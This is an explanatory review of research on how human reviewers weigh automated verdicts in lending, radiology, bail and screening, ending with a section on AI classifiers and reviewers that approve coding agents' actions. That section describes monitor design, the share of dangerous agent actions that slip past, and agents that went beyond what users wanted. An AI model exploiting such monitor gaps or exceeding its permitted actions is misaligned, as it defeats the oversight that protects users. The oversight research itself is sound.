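Direct evidence is scarce partly because the standard records don't identify the underwriter. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could identify the lender for each loan but not the person who approved it. Until 2018, federal mortgage data did not include the borrower's debt-to-income ratio or whether the lender had used an automated system. Rejected applicants also have no repayment record, so it is hard to tell whether an underwriter was right to refuse them.

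Lenders also often changed several things at once. Countrywide, for example, changed its staffing, pay and quality checks within a few months. Agarwal and Ben-David could learn more about individual loan officers because the bank they studied changed the pay of only one group and kept records of both groups' applications, including the rejected ones. Mortgage lenders do not appear to have run a similar trial in which only some underwriters saw the software's result.

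## Do reviewers follow the machine too much or too little?

Reviewers can follow the machine both too much and too little. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions but also didn't follow some correct ones, and would have done better by copying the AI every time.

Copying is a useful benchmark because a reviewer who copies every verdict is exactly as accurate as the software. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software must have introduced more errors than they corrected when they disagreed with it. Deferring more would have made that reviewer more accurate overall, even if they also accepted some wrong verdicts they should have caught.

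### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 227 professional radiologists relied on an AI that reads chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had a given abnormality. Sometimes they also saw the AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

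The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their average accuracy did not improve. Access to clinical history, which the AI never used, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

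*log odds after seeing the AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate + d × radiologist's own log odds.*

For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only the information the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an abnormality, and the AI then gives an estimate that is ten times more common in healthy patients than in patients with the abnormality. An ideal reader would lower the probability to 9 percent. A radiologist with a *b* of 0.26 would lower it only to about 35 percent.

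The radiologists also counted shared evidence twice, treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI put the probability of an abnormality between 20 and 60 percent, they tended to raise their estimates where an ideal reader would have lowered them, and their accuracy fell. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that the abnormality was absent, which is the closest equivalent of a first-pass approval.

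Underweighting on this scale would be expensive in the earlier example of 9,125 approved loans. A reviewer who gave the "accept" a weight of 0.26 but weighed everything else correctly would raise the threshold from 1 to 1.5 instead of 4.75. They would catch 68 of the 100 bad loans but wrongly reject about 1,390 good ones. The total cost would be about 1,990, compared with 1,500 for the ideal reviewer and 1,900 for someone who approved every file unread.

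The exact weight is uncertain. The estimate of *b* was 0.25 and 0.53 in two other versions of the model, though in every version the radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own reading. The radiologists also varied, and 48 percent did better with the AI than without it. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The cases came from past patients, so mistakes could not harm anyone.

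### A hundred experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

The results are in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. That second average depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

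One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same design and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People judging hotel reviews followed the AI enough to gain 14 points, but would have gained 4 more if they had always followed it. People identifying birds seem to have known when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

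The experiments varied widely, and most did not involve software that had already screened out bad cases. They also predate the strongest current systems. As AI improves, more reviewers will be like the people judging hotel reviews, who did more harm than good when they departed from the AI's advice.

Despite these losses, people can still contribute. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, pooled diagnoses from people and AI were more accurate than those from either alone across more than 2,100 realistic cases, because the two made different kinds of error. Pooling also does not require one person to decide when to believe the machine.

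### Judges who override the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether bail judges' overrides improved decisions. In a large mid-Atlantic city, an algorithm predicted each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges often overrode it, both to detain defendants it recommended releasing and to release defendants it recommended detaining.

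The difficulty is that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around this in three steps.

1. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took everyone below a given risk score and looked at how misconduct varied with the share that each judge released.
2. They extended that pattern to a hypothetical judge who released everyone below the score, which is what the algorithm would have done.
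3. They compared each real judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being more lenient.

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. But about 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm.

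Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

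An employer therefore cannot tell from the number of overrides whether a reviewer has good judgement. The result depends on an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, although Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several methods. All the judges saw the recommendations, so the study does not show how they would have decided without them.

### Lenders that were stricter than the software

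Mortgage lenders have also rejected many applications that the software accepted. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential federal data on applications from 2018 and 2019. The rates below come from a 2021 draft by Bhutta and colleagues, and the numbers of overrides are calculated from those rates.

| Software's verdict | Applications | Share the lender denied | Decisions against the software |
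|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 8.37 million | 6.9% | about 578,000 denials |
| Reject | 0.57 million | 60.4% | about 227,000 approvals |

The software had accepted more than 60 percent of the applications that were denied. Many of these denials did not contradict its assessment of risk. The underwriter might have been unable to verify the borrower's income, or the appraisal might have come in low. Other denials resulted from "overlays", a lender's own requirements on top of the software's. An underwriter who applies an overlay is following company policy, so the 6.9 percent does not measure individual underwriters' independence.

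Lenders varied greatly in strictness. Among White applicants with the same verdict and similar recorded risks, the strictest third of lenders had a denial rate about 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient third. The strict lenders' applicants were no riskier on paper. The researchers measured strictness on White applicants to keep any racial bias out of it.

Stricter lenders did screen out some bad loans. Among 48 lenders that made federally backed loans, they had fewer borrowers who fell 60 days behind in the first year, even after adjusting for credit scores, debts and down payments. That does not make the extra denials worthwhile. Bhutta and colleagues note that lenders may be strict because they fear having to buy back a loan or defend a lawsuit, and that tougher standards may not be fully justified when the government bears most of the credit risk.

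Among applications the software had accepted, lenders denied Black applicants 1.8 percentage points more often than White applicants with similar recorded risks. The researchers attribute at least part of such gaps to risks that the data did not record.

These figures do not describe lending from 1995 to 2008. By 2018, lenders had been through years of buyback demands and lawsuits over bad loans, and Fannie Mae had added minimum credit scores. In 2007, by contrast, Countrywide was paying processors to close accepted loans quickly. Federal data from 1995 to 2008 do not include the software's result, so nobody can calculate a comparable denial rate.

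### Breast screening

The best field evidence on an automated "normal" label comes from breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, there is a further discussion about whether to recall the woman for more tests.

In the German PRAIM study, which Nora Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, 119 radiologists screened about 460,000 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. They could choose a viewer in which an AI tagged the least suspicious scans as normal, and it gave this tag to 57 percent of the scans in the AI group. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the area.

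MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-scoring scans, marks around suspicious areas.

| Result per 1,000 women | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI |
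|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 | 21 | 19 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers in both MASAI and PRAIM, with little change in recalls. In MASAI, using AI also reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. MASAI's result is more trustworthy because PRAIM's radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the researchers had to adjust for those choices.

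In PRAIM, radiologists sent about 5 percent of the scans tagged "normal" (8,032) for further discussion. This led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or about one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with about one for every six across the whole AI group. The radiologists evidently did not treat the tag as final, and they may have given it too little weight. Whether 95 recalls per cancer is too many depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against needless tests.

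Radiologists did not usually follow the alerts either, changing their assessment for 1,077 of the 3,959 scans where one appeared. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancers being detected. The alerts therefore account for much of the extra detection, and the "normal" tag for little or none of it.

Cancers missed at screening show up only later. In January 2026 the MASAI researchers reported how many women were diagnosed with cancer between a clear screening and the next one due. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The result rules out a large overall increase in missed cancers. But radiologists could still have paid less attention to low-scoring scans and missed more cancers in them, with better detection in high-scoring scans hiding the loss.

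### What predicts the direction

| Setting | Reviewers' skill compared with the software | Was checking optional? | What the software gave | Who faced blame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | Better on the events where the aid failed | Yes | Instructions, or no alert | Nobody | Missed many unannounced events |
| Chest X-rays | Mostly worse | No | A probability | Nobody | Gave the AI too little weight |
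| Bail | Mostly worse | No | Release or detain | Judges, if a released defendant offended | Mostly harmful overrides |
| Mortgages, 2018–19 | Unknown | Mostly no | Accept or reject | Lenders, if a loan failed | Denied 7% of accepted applications |
| Breast screening | Unknown | No | A "normal" tag, score or alert | Radiologists, if they missed a cancer | Found more cancers |

Reviewers' skill predicts whether their overrides improve decisions better than it predicts how often they override. The good and bad judges overrode about equally often. In the meta-analysis, people working with AI did better on average than the AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI on their own, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

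The effort needed to check the software is a better predictor of which mistake reviewers make. The simulator students had to leave another task to read the gauges, and many apparently did not. The radiologists and judges had to examine the case whatever the software advised, so they had their own opinion to defend. Reviewers who must examine the case tend to give accurate software too little weight, while those who can skip the check tend to miss what the software missed. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fits this pattern less well, because its radiologists had the image in front of them and still followed many wrong suggestions, though they may have made some of those errors without the software.

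The difference between approvals and alarms is less clear. In Skitka's reactor scenario, people followed a false alarm much more often than a false all-clear. PRAIM's radiologists dismissed almost three-quarters of the alerts, but the alerts appeared after they had already judged those scans unsuspicious.

Blame can push reviewers to follow the software or to overrule it. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the state recommended leniency. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed. Mortgage lenders that feared having to buy back loans added rules of their own, whereas waivers in the 1990s had given lenders a reason to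 accept the software's decision. In each case, reviewers or their employers moved towards the decision that was safer for them.

### A trial of the "normal" label

None of these studies isolates how seeing an approval affects a reviewer. PRAIM and MASAI changed several things at once, including alerts and the number of readers. A screening programme could isolate this effect by taking only scans that the AI had passed and randomly hiding the "normal" label on half of them. The same number of radiologists would read both halves, with the same time and the same responsibility for mistakes.

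Real cancers are too rare among such scans for a small trial. If radiologists who did not see the label found cancers at the PRAIM rate of 20 in about 148,000 scans, the trial would need roughly 350,000 scans in each group to detect a fall by half among those who saw it. The programme could get an answer sooner by adding old scans that the AI had passed but that are known to contain cancers. It would need to count unnecessary recalls as well as missed cancers, because radiologists who used the label correctly should become somewhat more lenient.

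## Which review procedures keep human judgement independent?

Employers have several ways to stop reviewers from simply following the software, and each addresses a different reason for doing so. Asking underwriters to judge a file before they see the software's "accept" may help if the verdict anchors them. It doesn't help if they follow the software because they would lose a bonus by refusing the loan.

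### Judging the file first

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the software's verdict has to read the file without relying on it. They can revise the judgement afterwards, so they can still use whatever information the verdict contains.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's answers to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after giving their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start reported that finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who judged first.

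When the AI flagged nothing, which is the closer parallel to an automated approval, it made no clear difference whether radiologists judged before seeing its answers. They reported a finding 8 percent of the time if they judged first and 7 percent if they saw the AI's answers from the start.

Judging first did not make the radiologists more accurate either. They were right on 90 percent of findings, against 91 percent for the others and 94 percent for the AI alone. After seeing the AI's answers, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 initial answers, equal to about 5 percent of their disagreements with it. Judging first may therefore lead reviewers to anchor on their own answers instead of the software's. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30 percent of the way from their own estimate to an adviser's, when moving halfway would generally have been rational.

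The procedure cost little time. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image, though individuals varied widely.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal. A simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. These three slower designs did not differ significantly, and the paper mainly reports them together.

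| Correct answers | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Slower designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Workers using the slower designs followed 48 percent of the AI's wrong suggestions, compared with 64 percent for workers who saw its suggestions at once. But their overall accuracy barely changed, so they must have made more mistakes when the AI was right, roughly cancelling out the gain. The averages in the table imply that they got about 67 percent of meals right in those cases, compared with 72 percent for workers who saw the suggestions at once. Workers also gave the worst ratings to the designs that best kept them from following bad advice, so employers should expect complaints.

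Trials with doctors have had mixed results. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a model that is now outdated. Doctors scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors did significantly better when the AI went first.

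That trial also found, unexpectedly, that the AI's diagnoses matched the doctors' more often when it had been given their answers. Doctors who judged the case first then pasted their answers into the AI, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI had not been given a doctor's answers. A lender whose software reruns a file after the underwriter has commented on it should withhold those comments from the software.

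*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports better results for making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Physicians who received the advice after making an initial diagnosis were more accurate than those who received it along with the case, and better at telling correct advice from incorrect. All of them had to think aloud, though, which may have made them engage with the advice more than they would at work.

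Doctors sometimes change their first answer after seeing an AI's. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed difficult hormonal diseases and then read an AI's analysis. Each corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their initial errors, though they sometimes adopted the AI's mistakes. The AI's first choice was right in 57 percent of cases and the junior specialists' in 35 percent, so these doctors had much more to gain from changing their minds than the veterinary radiologists did.

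On this evidence, judging a case before seeing the automated verdict protects people from wrong advice more reliably than it improves their decisions overall. It also gives an employer a record of the reviewer's initial judgement, which ordinary loan files lack, and it may reassure the people affected. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's distrust of AI-assisted diagnosis disappeared when the doctor in the story reached a judgement before looking at the AI's output.

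### Hiding the verdict

A lender could hide the software's verdict from reviewers entirely. Reviewers then couldn't anchor on it, and colleagues would find it harder to argue that the software has already approved the loan. But reviewers who receive only approved files can work out the verdict. To hide it, the lender would also have to send them files the software declined, which gives them more to read.

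Hiding the automated verdict also deprives reviewers of information. In the earlier example of 9,125 approved loans, a reviewer who did not adjust for the approval did more harm than one who approved everything unread. The workers who judged meals without AI did by far the best on the meals that the AI got wrong, but the worst overall.

A lender could recover the information by combining the two judgements afterwards. The reviewer would rate how strongly the file points to a bad loan without seeing the software's verdict. The lender would then reject a file the software had approved only if the rating exceeded the justified threshold of 4.75. Reviewers would not have to decide how far to trust the software while reading the file. The method requires reviewers whose ratings are well calibrated, and it needs a correction if the reviewer and the software rely on the same evidence.

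*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a partial version proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. The AI would handle the cases on which it is confident. Doctors would handle the rest and see the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This protects doctors' judgement on the difficult cases, but they would no longer review the AI's confident approvals.

### Planting known bad files

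Reviewers tend to miss faults that they seldom see. Airport security's standard response to this problem is threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The tests therefore measure performance, make threats more common and supply feedback that real bags almost never provide, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out.

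A lender could plant bad loan files in the same way. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 approved files a week, and an average of two are bad. If the reviewer catches half of the bad files, about one a week gets through, and the lender may not find out which one for years.

To estimate a catch rate, *p*, from *n* bad files, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).*

If a reviewer catches 50 percent of bad files, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 bad files. Collecting that many real ones would take 48 weeks, and someone would have to identify them all, including those the reviewer missed. Planting bad files is faster, but it changes the reviewer's job.

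| Files planted per week | Weeks to reach 96 | Share of files that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 12 | 4.8% |
| 24 | 4 | 11.6% |

A reviewer who expects more bad files should need less evidence to reject one. Suppose an ideal reviewer has a discrimination of 1.5 and considers missing a bad loan 19 times as costly as rejecting a good one. With no planted test files, this reviewer would catch about 36 percent of bad loans and wrongly reject about 6 good ones a week. If the lender planted eight test files a week, and the reviewer minded missing one as much as missing a real bad loan, the catch rate would rise to about 76 percent, but the reviewer would also reject about 43 good borrowers a week. The lender would therefore be measuring a much stricter reviewer than it had before the test.

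Planting fewer files over a longer period reduces this distortion, as does pooling results across reviewers. Ten reviewers with two planted files each per week would see 100 in five weeks, although the result would describe the team, not any one person. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends aggregating data to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of representative threats that accounts for how hard each one is to see.

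Another difficulty is making the planted files realistic. Screeners have judged that about a quarter of the projected threat images contain visible artefacts, and a colleague's quickly forged pay slip may be easier to spot than a professional's. Old files that turned out to be fraudulent would make better tests. The lender should also plant files it knows are good, because a reviewer can catch every fraud by rejecting everything.

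### Random audits and the override rate

In an audit, someone with more time, and preferably more evidence, re-examines a random sample of the loans that the reviewer approved, so no fake files are needed. The prospect of an audit may counter pressure to approve, because careless approvals are more likely to be discovered. The auditor should not see the software's verdict or the reviewer's decision at first, since either could lead the auditor to repeat the original mistake. The auditor also needs some independence. At Countrywide, the division under audit paid staff bonuses for getting unfavourable findings overturned.

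Random audits show well how many bad loans get through. If a lender examines 300 randomly chosen approvals and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are bad. Measuring one reviewer's catch rate this way takes much more work. To find 96 bad files when 1 percent are bad, auditors would have to examine nearly a year of the reviewer's work, or about 9,600 files that the software had approved, including those the reviewer rejected.

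Managers may be tempted to use the override rate instead, because it costs nothing to collect. It equals

*(share of files that are bad × catch rate) + (share that are good × rate of wrong rejections).*

When 1 percent of files are bad, catching all of them instead of none raises the override rate by only one percentage point. The rate depends almost entirely on how often the reviewer rejects good files. Out of 200 files, two of them bad, one reviewer might reject both bad files and two good ones, while another rejects four good files and misses both bad ones. Both have an override rate of 2 percent. The good and bad bail judges were just as hard to tell apart by this measure.

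If reviewers never override an automated approval over many months, that suggests they aren't reading the files or are afraid to reject one. But a target for overrides would do more harm than good, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting files at random.

### Reasons for agreeing, and accountability

Disagreeing with the software often takes more work than agreeing with it, as it did for Kentucky's judges and for some of the online workers in the study by Beck and colleagues. Requiring reviewers to give a reason for every decision would remove that difference.

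It is doubtful whether writing reasons also improves people's judgement. *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports the result its title describes. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) studied 40 people working with an AI and found that those who expected to justify their strategy took more time. Neither experiment compared requiring reasons only for disagreement with requiring them for every decision, so the case for requiring them every time is mainly that agreeing and disagreeing then take similar effort.

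If reviewers had to write a note on every loan file, a reviewer with 200 files a week would spend nearly seven hours writing at two minutes a note, almost all of it about good loans. It would take less time to require reasons for every rejection and for a random sample of approvals, with the sample large enough that approval notes take about as much total effort as rejection notes. Reviewers should not learn which approvals need a note until after they decide, or they might take care over only those files.

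The effect of accountability depends on what people must answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) reported that students in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but they may already have been more careful people.

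*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a hiring experiment in which participants checked an automated system's recommendations more thoroughly if they were told it could make errors, but not if they were told they were responsible for the decision. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

Accountability can make a reviewer's judgement less independent if the reviewer knows what the boss wants. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that accountable people shift their decisions towards the known view of whoever will judge them. When they don't know that view, they think more carefully. An underwriter who reports to a sales manager knows which answer will please. Reporting to someone with no stake in closing the loan would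 remove that cue, and counting wrong rejections as well as missed bad loans would stop the underwriter from refusing everyone to be safe.

### What the law counts as human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants.

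Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a system's output), and disregard or reverse that output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

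Teaching reviewers about automation bias is a weak safeguard against wrong approvals. Students in Skitka's flight simulator who had the bias explained to them were no better at noticing problems that the automated aid had failed to announce. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require this for loan decisions, nor does it require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

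In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person formally makes the final decision. The case concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

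The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human reviewer. It also creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks deference can be justified, because the ideal reviewer of the 9,125 approved loans follows the software on about 96 percent of them and so draws strongly on its verdict for good reason. A high agreement rate alone cannot distinguish that reviewer from one who never opens the file.

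Article 22 also does little about wrong approvals. It protects the person the decision is about, and a borrower who gets a loan they should not have had is unlikely to complain. The investor or insurer who bears the loss has no claim under the article.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Under AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, meaningful involvement means that reviewers must actively check the recommendation instead of applying it routinely, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. This guidance comes closer than the European texts to describing good review. A lender could show its reviewers' authority by producing their contracts, but evidence of their competence would have to come from something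 like planted files.

### Does a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. They fail to spot the algorithm's mistakes, and their overrides often make decisions worse. The policies still reassure the public, so an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the person who signed off.

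Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

The evidence on overrides supports much of this criticism, though a minority of the bail judges improved on the algorithm. Green's argument is strongest where an agency has never checked whether its reviewers do the same.

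Some legal scholars object that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several others, such as slowing a process down, treating the people affected with dignity and giving them someone who must answer for the decision. An applicant may reasonably want to explain an illness to an underwriter even if the underwriter predicts defaults no better than the software. But this objection justifies having a person hear from the applicant, which a reviewer who signs approved files at a desk does not do.

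In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes supervising them better, through measures such as limited terms and collective decisions. These may help against pressure and gradual inattention, but two reviewers who both see the same automated "accept" could make the same mistake.

Green and these critics disagree less about procedure than about whether a lender can rely on a reviewer who hasn't yet been tested. Under Green's rule, the lender with 200 files a week could not count its reviewer as a safeguard until a test with planted files showed how many bad loans the reviewer caught. Laux's approach would let the lender start with the reviewer in place and improve the arrangement as problems emerged. If bad loans take years to default, the lender will find few problems unless it looks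 for them.

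## When an AI approves work before a person reviews it

People who supervise AI systems increasingly review work that a second AI system has already checked. The best-documented examples come from programming. One model writes code, another checks it for mistakes, and a person then reviews all of the code, part of it, or only what the second model rejects.

### Who signs off on AI-written code

A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone else normally reviews before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that the AI company runs on nearly all of its own pull requests. Several AI agents search the change for bugs at the same time, test their findings to remove false alarms, and post the rest as comments. The system cannot approve a change, so a person still has to.

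Before Anthropic introduced its automated review system, 16 percent of its pull requests received substantive comments. Now 54 percent do, and engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. The system never returns an "accept", but a review with no findings looks much like one. Engineers see such a review for 69 percent of changes shorter than 50 lines. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its products and tools. Claude typically writes and checks a change there before a person approves it.

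OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a looser arrangement on a team where people wrote none of the code. AI agents review each other's changes and revise them until every reviewing agent approves them. People may read a pull request but do not have to. If they choose which ones to read, they cannot tell from those how often the agents approve bad code overall.

### Automatic approval of agents' actions

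Coding agents also run commands, which can delete files or send data to the wrong place, so they have usually asked the user before taking a risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, partly because the same users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons, and would probably reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care.

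In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check called auto mode the default for individual and team users of its coding tool. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. A model called a classifier assesses everything else. Its fast first stage has instructions to err on the side of blocking.
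4. If the first stage blocks an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and may let it through.
5. If the second stage also blocks it, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might otherwise persuade it to approve something dangerous.

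OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. A separate AI reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four denials the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

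With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. OpenAI's guide to this feature, *Auto-review*, accurately calls it "a reviewer swap". Users never see the 713 approved actions, so they have not become more lenient about them. Some mortgage lenders also use this kind of referral-only review.

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 actions from ordinary work at the company and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The table's last column gives the pass ratio (the share of harmless actions passed divided by the share of dangerous actions passed), calculated from the published rates.

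| Version of the check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions passed | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 13.9 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.9 |

The second stage removes almost all of the false alarms, but it also makes an approval weaker evidence that an action is safe. An engineer who inspects an agent's work afterwards should therefore trust an approval from the full system less than one from the first stage alone. The figures are rough, since 17 percent of 52 is only about nine actions.

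### A planted test of human approval

Anthropic also ran the kind of planted test that mortgage lenders do not appear to have published. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They caught 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

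Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, from which one can work out the rest of the table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it let through. The gap is larger than chance would easily produce, although it depends on just six commands. Unlike the bad loans in the worked example, the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Placing these testers after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

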